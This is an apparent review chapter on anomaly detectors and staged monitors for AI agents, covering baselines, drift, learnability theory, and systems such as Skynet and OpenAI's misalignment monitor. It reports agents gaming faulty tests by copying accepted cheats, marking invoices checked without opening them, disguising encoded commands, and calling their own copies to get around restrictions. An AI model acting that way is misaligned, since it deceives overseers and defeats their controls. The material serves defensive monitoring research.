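In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why network operators rarely used anomaly detectors based on machine learning, despite extensive research on them. Their general answer was that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding things unlike any of them. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector learns only from ordinary traffic, so its users have to assume that this traffic includes every kind of harmless activity. The paper also gives more specific reasons, which apply to agents to different degrees.

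A network anomaly detector flags traffic as abnormal, but the operator needs to know whether it is bad. Sommer and Paxson call this the semantic gap. Whether traffic is bad depends partly on local policy, since one network may forbid file sharing that another allows. The gap should be narrower for agents, because a trace usually contains the user's request, while network traffic seldom includes a statement of its purpose. A detector that reads only tool counts or the lengths of results loses this advantage.

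Variability is at least as serious a problem for agents. Sommer and Paxson pointed out that even basic features of a single network's traffic, such as its volume and mix of applications, can vary enormously over short periods. An office agent that accepts any request may vary even more, and Abbasi and colleagues expect agents' tools, tasks and domains to differ between organisations as well as over time. Network traffic becomes steadier when averaged over longer periods, but doing the same across an agent's sessions would hide the theft of a single payroll file.

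Errors in intrusion detection also have more serious consequences than a bad book recommendation from a shop. A false alarm takes an analyst's time, and a miss can let an attacker in. The same applies to monitoring agents when alarms go to a person. A false alarm matters less when the monitor blocks one tool call and the agent tries another way, as in Anthropic's coding agent.

Sommer and Paxson also complained that researchers lacked good public data, largely because real traffic contains private information. Agent traces present the same problem because they contain people's mail and files. Developers can produce unlimited traces in test environments, whereas network researchers had to simulate whole networks to do the same. But the failed transfer from AgentDrift to AgentDojo shows the risk of relying on artificial data.

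They advised looking for a particular kind of attack in a particular setting. Results for agents are consistent with this advice. TraceAegis did well on agents that followed a fixed procedure, where there was little legitimate variety to learn.

Security teams are divided on whether they can establish baselines for agents, which are records of ordinary behaviour that a detector compares new behaviour with. Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural security software, surveyed security professionals for a report published in November 2026. In the survey, 46% said they could not establish safe baselines for agent activity (Geller, 2026, *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents*). But about two in five rated their organisations very or extremely effective at establishing baselines, according to Pogorelec. About half reported keeping baselines for agents, compared with 76% for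 user sign-ins.

Respondents rated their own organisations, so the survey measures their confidence in their baselines rather than how well the baselines work. The sponsor also benefits if companies believe they have a problem with baselines. Respondents described one difficulty that is specific to agents. A software company's security chief gave the example of AI activity that lasts 30 seconds on a virtual machine. The team may see the network traffic but be unable to tell which agent produced it, so it can't add the traffic to any agent's baseline.

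### When misbehaviour is part of the baseline

Harmful behaviour can be common enough to look ordinary. For example, Goodfire found reward hacking in 50–96% of benchmark sessions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how quickly it can become common, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, and the instructions told agents not to write code for particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit correct code, which would always fail that test, or stop and report the fault. A cheating agent made its code return the expected wrong answer.

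Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams and let them see a shared file of their teammates' earlier submissions. A program labelled submissions in the file "accepted" if their code passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Seeing a single accepted cheat was often enough to make an agent cheat, as these results for three models show.

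| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the file | Cheated with one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

The 44% for GPT-5.6 Luna looks inconsistent with the 7% for agents working alone, but a separate experiment suggests an explanation. A sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted raised the number of single agents that cheated to 30 of 68. Without that sentence, and with an empty file, 4 of 68 team agents cheated.

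The label only partly controlled copying. A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as a kind of permission, and that the file also shows them a method that passes when every correct solution fails.

Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share that cheated reached only 12% after three rounds.

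These results suggest how an anomaly detector would behave, though Vaid did not train one on these sessions. About 7% of sessions were cheats when agents worked alone, so a detector trained on those sessions might still treat cheating as uncommon. If the company trained it on the last of those network rounds, 30% of its "ordinary" sessions would be cheats. Because these cheats share a method, the detector would learn to treat them as normal. In a team where 94% cheated, it could flag the honest agent that stopped and reported the faulty test, and pass the others.

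The danger probably differs between models and tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so which models copy more may depend on the setting. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and most of the experiments began with a planted cheat. The habit did not always last, as none of 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved to a second problem. But it could carry over within a single conversation, where the cheating rate on the next problem was 70% for agents previously shown an accepted cheat and 32% for those that had started with an empty file.

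A company can try to remove bad sessions before training. Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026), in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, explain that an autoencoder trained on contaminated data can learn to copy the anomalies well and then pass real threats as harmless. Their remedy uses the first ten rounds of an autoencoder's training. After each round t, it measures the similarity sᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ between example i and its copy. It then calculates how unevenly that similarity changes,

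σᵢ = standard deviation of sᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ − sᵢ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ over the ten rounds.

The network learns the patterns in common examples early, so its copies of them should improve steadily, while its copies of rare examples should fluctuate. An isolation forest picks out the examples with unusual values of σᵢ, and the method deletes them before the company trains its real detector.

Masakuna and colleagues tested the method on network attacks, card fraud, heart recordings and images. It raised F1 by 11.2% on average while keeping at least 90% of the normal examples. But it didn't work well when the data were heavily contaminated, because it relies on anomalies being rare. It also removed some examples from data that contained no anomalies. For an agent monitor, the removed examples could be the tax audits and other rare jobs that are most important to include in the baseline. Cleaning therefore suits a log with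 a few scattered hijacks better than one in which a third of the agents cheat.

### Drift and the dilemma of retraining

Even a clean baseline goes out of date, as in the earlier example of agents that gained a browser. A new version of the underlying model may make more calls for the same task or write longer messages. The operator may not know when this happens, because providers can change a model's weights and safety policies without changing the address customers use (*Test Before You Deploy*, 2026).

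*Recursive Governance* (2026) describes two ways a new model version can undermine a monitor that compares an agent's written reasoning with a learned reference path. The monitor can raise alarms about harmless changes, and it can also give the operator false assurance because the old reference no longer distinguishes good behaviour from bad. The paper proposes suspending the agent, discarding the reference and building a new one in a validation run before the agent returns to work. This is safer than comparing a new model with an old reference, but it takes the agent out of service and requires the operator to know that the model has changed.

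Many companies would probably rather retrain continuously on recent sessions, which forces them to choose how far back the baseline should go. Suppose a detector retrains every night on the last W days and flags any kind of session that makes up less than 0.5% of them. On the same day, two new behaviours appear in the fleet. Harmless browser sessions make up 5% of traffic, or 500 a day, and sessions in which the agent marks invoices as checked without opening them make up 1%, or 100 a day. After d days, a behaviour with daily share s makes up sd/W of the baseline, so the detector stops flagging it when

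d = 0.005W / s.

| | Baseline of 100 days | Baseline of 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Days on which browser sessions raise alarms | 10 | 1 |
| False alarms from browser sessions | 5,000 | 500 |
| Days on which unchecked invoices raise alarms | 50 | 5 |

The long baseline produces ten times as many false alarms. The short one gives reviewers only five days to notice the unchecked invoices before the detector accepts them as normal. The period of false alarms and the time reviewers have are both proportional to W, so shortening one shortens the other. Under this rule, the detector would never accept harmful behaviour as normal if it stayed below 0.5% of traffic, which makes common misbehaviour the greater danger.

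Reviewers can escape the dilemma if they recognise the harm and remove the harmful sessions from the baseline before the next retraining. On the first day, though, they would have to find 100 unchecked invoices among 600 alarms from the new behaviours alone. A tired reviewer might reasonably conclude that the new browser had caused them all and approve the whole batch. The company could avoid some of this by running the agent with its new browser in a test environment and adding the test sessions to the baseline before the release.

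### Baselines for each role and checks against the request

One reply to these criticisms is that the company should give each role its own baseline, so that the detector estimates p⁺(x | role) instead of p⁺(x).

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) does this for computer security. Its system learns what is normal for each person, device, service or job, and flags attributes that are new for that identity and unusual volumes of activity. For each type of identity, an isolation forest also analyses hourly summaries, including counts of actions, refusals and destinations. The paper argues that only behaviour can reveal an attacker who has a valid login and uses permitted tools. The hijack in the invoice session was such an attack, since the agent sent the file with its own mail tool.

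Narrow baselines are built from less data. If the company divides its 10,000 daily sessions evenly among 50 roles, each role has 200 a day. A conformal threshold with a 0.1% limit on false alarms needs at least 999 calibration sessions, or about five days of a role's traffic, and the company has to collect them again after every change. An agent that exists for 30 seconds can't build up its own history, so its baseline has to come from other agents doing the same kind of task. Separate baselines also don't help when all the agents in a role share the same bad behaviour.

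Another approach is to judge each action against the user's request. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) notes that some behaviours are anomalous only in relation to the task's intent, a specification or a safety requirement. This standard could correct both of the detector's mistakes in the opening table. The export for the tax audit is acceptable because someone asked for it, even though such requests are rare. If the agent was asked to check invoices and marks them as checked without opening them, it has not done the task, even if it often behaves this way.

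In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer read each submission and decided whether to accept it. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, even though it was the same model that readily cheated as a worker. The reviewer could judge the code against a stated rule, so it did not matter how many other agents had broken that rule. Rejection did not stop cheating from spreading, however. The cheat was still visible in the shared file, and 59 of the 172 workers who saw it went on to cheat.

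*Agent-Sentry* (2026) combines learned patterns with a check on intent. It records the source of every tool argument's value and learns which combinations are typical of legitimate sessions. In the invoice session, the outside address came from the text of an email, whereas a request to write to the payroll bureau might include the address. A language model compares the action with the user's intent in the small share of cases that the learned patterns and some fixed checks leave unresolved. On two public benchmarks combined, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed 95.4% of harmless sessions. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, about 29% of its blocks would be correct.

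Because the language model receives only the cases that the earlier stages leave unresolved, a harmful habit that those stages had learned as legitimate might never reach it. Also sending it a random sample of the familiar sessions would give it some chance of detecting such habits.

Checking an agent's actions against the user's request also produces false alarms, as AlignmentCheck's results on AgentDrift showed, and it can't reveal harm spread over several innocent-looking sessions. How well it works also depends on how specific the request is. "Pay the June invoice" rules out sending the payroll file, but "sort out my inbox" leaves unclear whether the agent may delete old mail. When the request is unclear, a reviewer has to consider what this user, or people in the same role, usually want, which again requires a baseline.

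## How far a detector can recognise a new kind of failure

A novel failure is a harmful behaviour of a kind absent from the detector's training data and instructions. One example is raising a score by adding orders nobody had asked for, which Gemini never flagged. A reviewer that compares actions with the user's request might catch a novel failure, because it doesn't need a list of everything that could go wrong. An unsupervised detector might too.

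To catch a novel failure, a detector needs an encoding that preserves whatever is wrong with the session. If the office agent started paying invoices into an account one digit away from the right one, the tool counts would stay the same, so a detector that used only those counts would miss the failure. The failure must also raise the score more than harmless novelties do, such as the first tax audit. Otherwise, any threshold that catches the failure will also flag the audit. Theoretical work shows why training on ordinary sessions can't guarantee that failures will score higher than harmless novelties.

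### Density depends on the representation

Suppose a detector has learned the density p⁺ of ordinary behaviour without any error. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that it can still rank anomalies wrongly, because density depends on how the builder represents the data. Density is probability per unit of a scale, so stretching part of the scale lowers the density there. If an increasing function f turns each value x into z = f(x), the new density is

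p(z) = p(x) / f′(x),

where f′(x), the slope of f, is the amount of stretching at x.

Take a feature that follows the standard normal distribution. Its density is 0.399 at 0 and 0.0044 at 3, so a detector that looks for low density will flag 3 long before 0. Now replace each value with its percentile, the share of values below it. The value 0 becomes 0.5 and 3 becomes 0.9987. The slope of the percentile function at x equals the density at x, so the formula gives

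p(0.5) = 0.399 / 0.399 = 1 and p(0.9987) = 0.0044 / 0.0044 = 1.

Converting the values to percentiles gives each one a density of 1, so density gives the detector no basis for flagging one value over another. The conversion loses no information, since anyone can reverse it.

A more routine change can reverse a ranking. Suppose the company measures the length of tool results and finds two groups among the remaining sessions.

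| Length of results | Share of sessions | Average density per character | Average density per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 characters | 1% | 0.0011 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 characters | 50% | 0.00006 | 0.50 |

A detector that measures length in characters would score the very short results as more normal than the long ones, although the long ones are fifty times as common. Using the logarithm of the length would reverse that ranking.

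Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can rank the points by density in almost any order. With two or more features, it can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. So training an encoder to produce a bell-shaped cloud of embeddings doesn't guarantee that harmful sessions will be at the cloud's edge.

Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that builders rarely tamper with their features to hide anomalies, but builders often use an encoding designed for another purpose. A sentence encoder, for example, may not separate harmful from harmless actions. The formula applies only to continuous features, and the text of a trace is discrete. Discrete text has a similar problem, though, because the probability of a "kind" of session depends on whether the builder counts two slightly different sessions as the same kind.

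The ratio p⁻(x) / p⁺(x) from the previous section avoids the problem. Changing the scale divides both densities by the same f′(x), which cancels. But the ratio requires an estimate of p⁻, the density of harmful behaviour, and for a novel failure the company can only guess at that density.

### When ordinary sessions are enough

Perhaps some other method of learning from ordinary sessions could work without that guess. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied when this is possible. "Out-of-distribution" means drawn from a different source than the training data. In the notation used here, a detector with false-alarm rate F that misses a share M of harmful sessions has an expected error of

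(1 − π)F + πM,

where π is the base rate. The problem is learnable if a single method, given only ordinary examples, gets arbitrarily close to the best detector in its family as the examples accumulate. It has to do so at a guaranteed rate for every combination of harmless and harmful behaviour under consideration, and for every base rate.

Training on harmless sessions alone can't guarantee finding the best detector in a family when harmless and harmful sessions overlap, provided that the family includes a detector that passes every harmless session and another that flags every harmful one. A detector that passes everything and one that flags everything are enough to meet this condition. For example, suppose exports of the customer list make up 10% of harmless sessions and 50% of harmful ones, the encoding doesn't distinguish harmless exports from harmful ones, and all other sessions are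 easy to classify. If π is the share of sessions that are harmful, flagging the exports gives an error of 0.1(1 − π), and passing them gives 0.5π. Flagging is better if more than one session in six is harmful, and passing is better if fewer are. Neither π nor the 50% figure can be estimated from harmless sessions, however many there are, so the better choice can't be determined from them.

A richer encoding can reduce the overlap, since sessions with the same tool counts may have different full traces. Fang and colleagues therefore also considered the case with no overlap at all, and found that learning can still be impossible. Their theorem has three conditions:

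- the family of detectors has limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension, which neural networks of a fixed size normally have);
- for every possible input, some detector in the family would flag it;
- there is no limit to how many different inputs a detector in the family may accept.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved similar results for AUROC, so choosing a threshold isn't the only difficulty.

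*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that learning is still impossible in general without overlap, even with no limit on how flexible detectors can be and when the number of examples needed can vary from case to case. The proof uses detectors that each accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. However many ordinary numbers a method has seen, it can't tell which of the remaining numbers is the exception. The paper also shows that no method can guarantee an expected error below π(1 − π) in every case. For the company's fleet, where π, the share of harmful sessions, is 0.2%, this bound is 0.1996%, while a monitor that never raised an alarm would have an error of 0.2%.

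These are worst cases, and further assumptions make learning possible. The table combines results from Fang and colleagues and from Garov and Chaudhuri. Every row assumes no overlap.

| Further assumption | Is the problem learnable? |
|---|---|
| None | Not in general |
| The number of possible inputs is finite | Yes, if the family contains nearly every possible detector |
| A gap of known size separates harmless from harmful | Yes |
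| The density of harmless or harmful behaviour has a known degree of smoothness | Yes |
| Harmless behaviour fills a convex region (one without dents or holes) | Not in general, with two or more features |
| The region is convex and harmless behaviour has a density | Yes |

In the last row and the rows about gaps and smoothness, the company may be unable to say in advance how many examples it needs. It can do so if it knows the gap or smoothness and harmless behaviour stays within a region of known size. Traces of limited length are finite in number, but there are far too many for a company ever to see most of them, so the row about finite inputs is less encouraging than it looks.

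The assumption of a gap is the easiest to turn into a detector. If every harmful session is more than a distance τ from every harmless one, the detector can accept any new session within τ of a harmless training session and flag the rest. It never misses a harmful session, because none is within τ of a harmless one. Its false alarms become rarer as the training sessions cover more of ordinary behaviour.

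But the company has to know τ beforehand, and it can't learn τ from ordinary sessions. It can measure the distance to the failures it has already seen, but a new kind may be closer. The distance also depends on the encoding, so the difficulty that Le Lan and Dinh describe applies here too. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties such as gaps. The theorems also cover only methods that learn solely from ordinary examples. A prompted reviewer also uses general knowledge of what harm looks like, and a semi-supervised detector also uses examples of known failures.

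### Whether labels for known failures help with unknown ones

*Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019) introduced Deep SAD, a method that trains on many unlabelled examples and a few labelled ones. A neural network φ turns each example into a point, and training tries to gather ordinary examples around a fixed centre c. With n unlabelled examples xᵢ and m labelled examples vⱼ, it minimises

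L = 1/(n + m) × [ Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + η Σⱼ (‖φ(vⱼ) − c‖²)^yⱼ ]

plus a standard penalty on large weights. The label yⱼ is +1 for a normal example and −1 for an anomaly, and η sets how much the labelled examples count. The exponent −1 turns the squared distance upside down. A known anomaly at distance 0.5 from the centre therefore adds 1/0.25 = 4 to the labelled sum, while one at distance 2 adds only 0.25. Training pushes known anomalies outwards, and the anomaly score of a new example is its distance from c.

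An ordinary classifier learns what known anomalies have in common. Deep SAD only requires them to be far from the centre of the normal data, in any direction, which leaves room for other kinds of anomaly. It was tested on three image datasets with ten classes each. In each test, one class was treated as normal, the labelled anomalies came from one of the other nine, and the test anomalies came from all nine, so eight kinds were new. With few labels, a supervised classifier often missed the new kinds, while Deep SAD detected them better and still benefited from the labels. Detection also improved when the labelled anomalies came from more classes. But these results are averages, which can rise even if some kinds of anomaly become harder to detect.

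*ADBench* (2022), a large comparison of anomaly detectors, found that semi-supervised detectors often outperformed unsupervised ones when a small share of anomalies were labelled. But the labelled examples and test anomalies came from the same datasets, so the gain may not extend to new kinds of anomaly.

Training a detector on labelled failures can make it worse at finding other kinds of anomaly. Suppose ordinary sessions have two independent features, each following the standard normal distribution. The first, z₁, is high when the agent writes to unusual recipients, and the second, z₂, is high when it rushes through its checks. All the company's known failures involve unusual recipients. An unsupervised detector uses both features, while one trained on the labelled failures learns to use only z₁. Each detector has a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary sessions.

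| Session | Unsupervised: flags if z₁² + z₂² ≥ 9.21 | Labelled: flags if z₁ ≥ 2.33 |
|---|---|---|
| Known kind of failure, z₁ = 2.8 and z₂ = 0 | 7.84, missed | 2.8, caught |
| New kind of failure, z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 4 | 16, caught | 0, missed |

*Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ye, Chen and Zheng, 2021) compared detectors' recall at the same false-alarm rate and found that training on labelled anomalies can raise or lower recall for other kinds of anomaly, depending on the situation. If the company adds its known incidents to the training data, its detector may therefore become better or worse at catching other failures. Keeping a separate unsupervised detector running would let the company still catch the failures that detector finds.

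These studies are from 2019 to 2022 and did not use agent traces. In the more recent MAADBench, a few labels improved the best overall score, but that score doesn't show how much the labels helped with kinds of mistake they didn't cover.

### Skynet and anomalies absent from training

*Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector for novel failures on agent traces. Skynet turns each trace into a graph whose nodes are steps. The links show which step came next, which agent delegated work to another, and where each piece of data went. One network encodes what happened at each step, such as the tool used and whether the call succeeded, and a second network encodes the shape of the graph.

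Training uses 4,494 harmless traces. For each one, Zhang and colleagues generate harmless variants, for example by reordering independent steps, and train the networks to place them close to the original. They also generate faulty variants, which the networks learn to place far away. Each faulty variant breaks one of four rules:

- agents keep to their roles;
- information comes from expected sources;
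- agents complete the steps and hand-offs that later work depends on;
- retries and loops come to an end.

Skynet then groups the encoded harmless traces around 150 centres. It scores a new trace by its squared distance to the nearest centre and sets the threshold at a high percentile of the harmless training traces' scores. This resembles the detector with a known gap, except that Zhang and colleagues choose the threshold to limit false alarms and can't know whether all harmful traces score above it.

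| Test collection | Number of anomalies | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench (unsafe behaviour in safety tests) | 111 | 100% |
| AgentErrorBench (mistakes without an attacker) | 200 | 100% |
| ATBench (attacks and agents' own failures) | 497 | 82.7% |
| All three | 808 | 89.4% |

Skynet flagged 5 of 562 harmless test traces, or 0.89%. At these rates, it would catch about 18 of the fleet's 20 harmful sessions a day and raise about 89 false alarms, so 17% of its alarms would be correct. The test produced only five false alarms, so the actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be between 0.3% and 2.1%.

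Skynet's recall on ATBench varied with the source of the risk. Skynet caught all 25 cases of malicious tool execution and 95% of direct prompt injections, but only 76% of agents' own failures and 74% of indirect injections, the kind of attack in the invoice session. Zhang and colleagues explain that these traces most closely resemble harmless ones, and suggest adding checks that read the content. *TRACE* (2026) presents another graph detector with the same limit. It learns its representation from harmless activity alone, and may give a low score to an attack that closely reproduces ordinary activity.

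It is less clear how new these anomalies were to Skynet. It had not been trained on any of the three collections, but its builders chose the four rules because known kinds of failure break them. Prompt injection, for example, commonly breaks the rules about roles and sources. Without the faulty variants, recall fell from 94.8% to 90.7%, which suggests that Skynet doesn't depend heavily on them. However, the full version's recall differed by more than that between this experiment and the main one (94.8% against 89.4%), so the size of the effect is uncertain. Replacing the 150 centres with one lowered recall much more, to 65.6%.

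A more serious doubt is that the harmless test traces all came from the same collection as the training traces, while every anomaly came from elsewhere. Skynet may have detected the change of collection as well as the failures. Zhang and colleagues argue, correctly, that using collections from independent groups avoids the bias of testing on data designed alongside the detector, but it also means that source and harm change together. AgentErrorBench shares two of its three task environments with the training data, so unfamiliar tasks can't explain the whole result. But Guardian, another graph detector in the comparison, also caught every anomaly in the first two collections, with even fewer false alarms, and only 18% in ATBench. The anomalies in the first two collections may therefore just be easy to tell apart from the harmless traces.

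*ATBench* (2026) contains paired safe and unsafe traces, so Skynet could have been tested more fairly on both. If it flagged most of the safe traces too, its 82.7% recall would be weak evidence that it can recognise harm. This is a real possibility, because Abbasi and colleagues' combined detector flagged hijacked and harmless sessions at almost the same rate when it was moved between benchmarks.

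### Why a held-out category is only partly new

Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations, including Skynet's. Eight tested how detectors cope with change only in a limited form, such as unseen types of anomaly, and three did not test it at all. A common method is to leave a known category of failure out of training and then test on it. For example, *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tests trained detectors on seven held-out groups of attacks, aligned with risk categories from OWASP, a software security non-profit.

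Testing a detector on a category of failure held out of its training shows whether it can generalise beyond its labelled examples, but a held-out category is less new than a failure nobody has thought of. The researchers already know about the category when they choose the features and decide what the trace should record. Categories also overlap, so a detector trained on direct prompt injections has learned something about indirect ones, because both contain instructions that conflict with the agent's task. If the same people built all the categories with the same models and tools, the held-out one may also share incidental features with the rest.

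Testing on a small number of categories also gives weak evidence about how a detector will do on the next one. Suppose a detector does well on all seven held-out groups, and new kinds of failure are random draws from the same source. It could still plausibly fail on about a third of new kinds, since a detector with a 35% failure rate has a 5% chance of passing all seven tests. Real new failures aren't random draws either, because some are new precisely because existing categories didn't cover them and existing detectors missed them.

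Researchers can come closer to testing a detector on new failures by freezing it before anyone designs the test. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* partly does this in computer security. It uses 26 types of simulated anomaly in two batches, and the researchers wrote the second batch only after freezing the detection rules. They therefore couldn't tune the rules to the new types, but both batches still come from the same simulated world. A stronger test would use failures invented by a separate team or incidents discovered after the freeze, along with harmless sessions from the same agents and period. An agent or attacker that adapts to the detector would still be harder to catch than the failures in such a test, because it can search for harmful behaviour that the detector scores as ordinary.

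## Combining detectors in stages and counting what they miss

Every kind of detector misses something, and careful review of every session is expensive, so companies that monitor many agents often combine detectors in stages. A detector that needs little compute, such as a probe or a small classifier, scores every session. A prompted reviewer reads the sessions it flags, and people read those that the reviewer also flags.

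The loose threshold from the 10,000-session fleet suits the first stage because it misses few harmful sessions. Suppose the reviewer keeps 90% of the true alarms that reach it and 10% of the false ones. On an average day, the monitor would then produce these figures:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 20 | 9,980 | 0.2% | |
| Flagged by the first stage | 18 | 200 | 8% | 90% |
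| Flagged by both stages | 16.2 | 20 | 45% | 81% |

People read about 36 sessions a day instead of 218, which takes nine hours instead of 55. The strict threshold alone would leave them less to read, but it catches only 12 harmful sessions. The language model reads 218 sessions instead of 10,000, which costs about 2% as much as having it read them all.

Let R₁ and F₁ be the recall and false-alarm rate of the first stage, and let R₂ and F₂ be the shares of its true and false alarms that the second stage keeps. Overall recall is R₁R₂, the overall false-alarm rate is F₁F₂, and

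precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × R₁/F₁ × R₂/F₂.

In the fleet, the second stage multiplies the odds of harm by 9, from 0.09 to about 0.81.

The company has to measure R₂ and F₂ on sessions that the first stage flagged, because those sessions include the tax audit and other harmless work that looks strange. A reviewer might clear nearly all ordinary sessions and still flag half of these false alarms, for the same reasons that the first detector did. People would then have to read 116 sessions a day, and precision would be only 14%. A reviewer that checks actions against the user's request is therefore probably a better second stage after a detector based on tool counts than another statistical detector.

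Anthropic's two-stage monitor for its coding agent shows roughly what is achievable. Its published error rates imply that the slower check kept about 5% of the fast filter's false alarms and 89% of its true alarms, although the 89% figure is rough.

The second stage can't catch a harmful session that the first stage didn't flag. A company could lower the first threshold further, so that the first stage caught 98% of harmful sessions and flagged 10% of harmless ones. The reviewer would then read about 1,018 sessions a day. With R₂ and F₂ unchanged, overall recall would rise to 88% and precision would fall to 15%. In practice, precision might fall less, because the extra harmless sessions have lower scores and may be easier to dismiss.

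Alternatively, the company could run two different detectors in the first stage and send the reviewer anything that either one flags. Suppose an added unsupervised detector catches one of the two harmful sessions that the first detector misses, and flags another 100 harmless ones. Overall recall rises to about 86%, and people read about 11 more sessions a day. The added workload stays small because the second stage removes most of the extra false alarms before anyone reads them.

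### Layers at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on October 29, describes a monitor with four automated layers:

- layer 0, activation probes;
- layer 1, a model-based reviewer;
- layer 2, an investigative agent;
- layer 3, an automated investigation.

People then respond to what the layers find, aiming to intervene before an incident escalates. The probes suit the first layer because they use little compute. An investigating agent uses far more compute per case, but it can look for evidence outside the trace that triggered the alert.

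OpenAI's earlier, simpler monitor used GPT-5.4, then the company's most powerful model, to read 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, including everything each agent saw, did and wrote in its reasoning. People received the more serious cases within 30 minutes. The monitor found agents that disguised commands by encoding them, called other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, tried to upload files to the public internet and tried to plant instructions for their users. OpenAI reported no real cases of sabotage, scheming or sandbagging. Most of the misbehaviour it saw came from agents too intent on finishing, or seeming to finish, their tasks.

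When the monitor and the agent are the same model, finding no scheming is weaker evidence that there was none, because a model that had begun to scheme might not report itself. This would be an extreme case of shared errors. OpenAI accepted the concern and said it reviewed each session several times with different models, including older ones.

OpenAI evaluates the layered system using recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the monitor. Recorded incidents can show whether the monitor would catch a known failure again. Simulated attacks test it on failures that somebody has imagined, and red-teamers can adapt when the monitor catches them. Only an audit of current traffic can find real harm that the monitor is missing now.

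Monitoring of this kind can take a noticeable share of a company's computing budget. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, that a new system for monitoring OpenAI's riskiest work added about 20% to the compute cost of whatever it covered. OpenAI introduced the system after the Hugging Face break-in and said it would not charge customers for it. Most of the cost of such monitoring presumably comes from the models that read and investigate.

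Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a commercial service with three layers. In the first, statistical and small machine-learning models flag unusual sessions. The second applies reasoning to the flagged sessions and produces a verdict with a written explanation, and the third examines individual tool calls and their parameters. The service looks for tool misuse, privilege abuse, failures that spread between agents, agents that abandon their role, and runaway resource use. It works on logs outside the live workflow, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but it also can't block tool calls.

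The overview gives no recall or false-alarm rate. It does state that agents can be monitored only if they run on Google's own runtime, use its development kit and record their prompts and responses. Other agents don't appear in the list from which customers choose what to monitor, so a company that treated the list as a complete inventory wouldn't know which of its agents were unmonitored.

### What a cheap first stage loses

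*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) directly measures what staging detectors saves and what it misses. The first stage is a gate, a set of rules that selects which of an agent's pending actions a language model should examine. Some rules check only the action, such as for a pattern in a shell command. Others also require something earlier in the trace, such as sensitive data entering the session before an outgoing transfer. In the invoice session, a rule about outgoing mail after an outside message would select steps 4 and 5, and the language model would have to tell the theft from the message to Dana.

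The language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reads the task, the agent's recent records and a description of the rules that fired. It classifies the action as benign, suspicious or malicious. After one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones, the system flags the session, blocks the action and terminates the agent.

The researchers began with a simple gate and generic audit instructions, and had a language model revise both over five rounds. In each round it saw examples of missed harmful runs and wrongly flagged harmless ones from a set of 80. The system accepted a revision only if it raised

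J = R − F − 0.1 × C/C₀,

where C is the number of tokens that auditing uses per run and C₀ is that number for the starting version. With this weighting, saving half of the original tokens is worth as much as five percentage points of recall.

The test used 149 recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of workplace tasks in which simulated colleagues sometimes press the agent to do something unsafe. Of these runs, 81 were harmful. None of the test tasks were used for tuning.

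| Version | Recall | False-alarm rate | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Untuned gate | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Tuned gate | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned gate used less than a third of the tokens and lost about nine points of recall. The untuned version did much worse, but probably not mainly because of its gate, which still sent most actions for audit. It also used the generic audit instructions, so better-worded instructions for the language model probably account for much of the improvement from 37% to 73%.

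The lower false-alarm rate is less certain than the saving in tokens. The tuned version flagged four of the 68 harmless runs, while the full audit flagged eight. In a separate validation set, the tuned version flagged eight of 33 harmless runs, twice as many as the untuned version, even though most of the tasks in that set had also appeared in tuning.

Ten harmful runs set off the full audit but not the tuned monitor. In five of them the gate let the decisive action through:

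- an upgrade of a software dependency;
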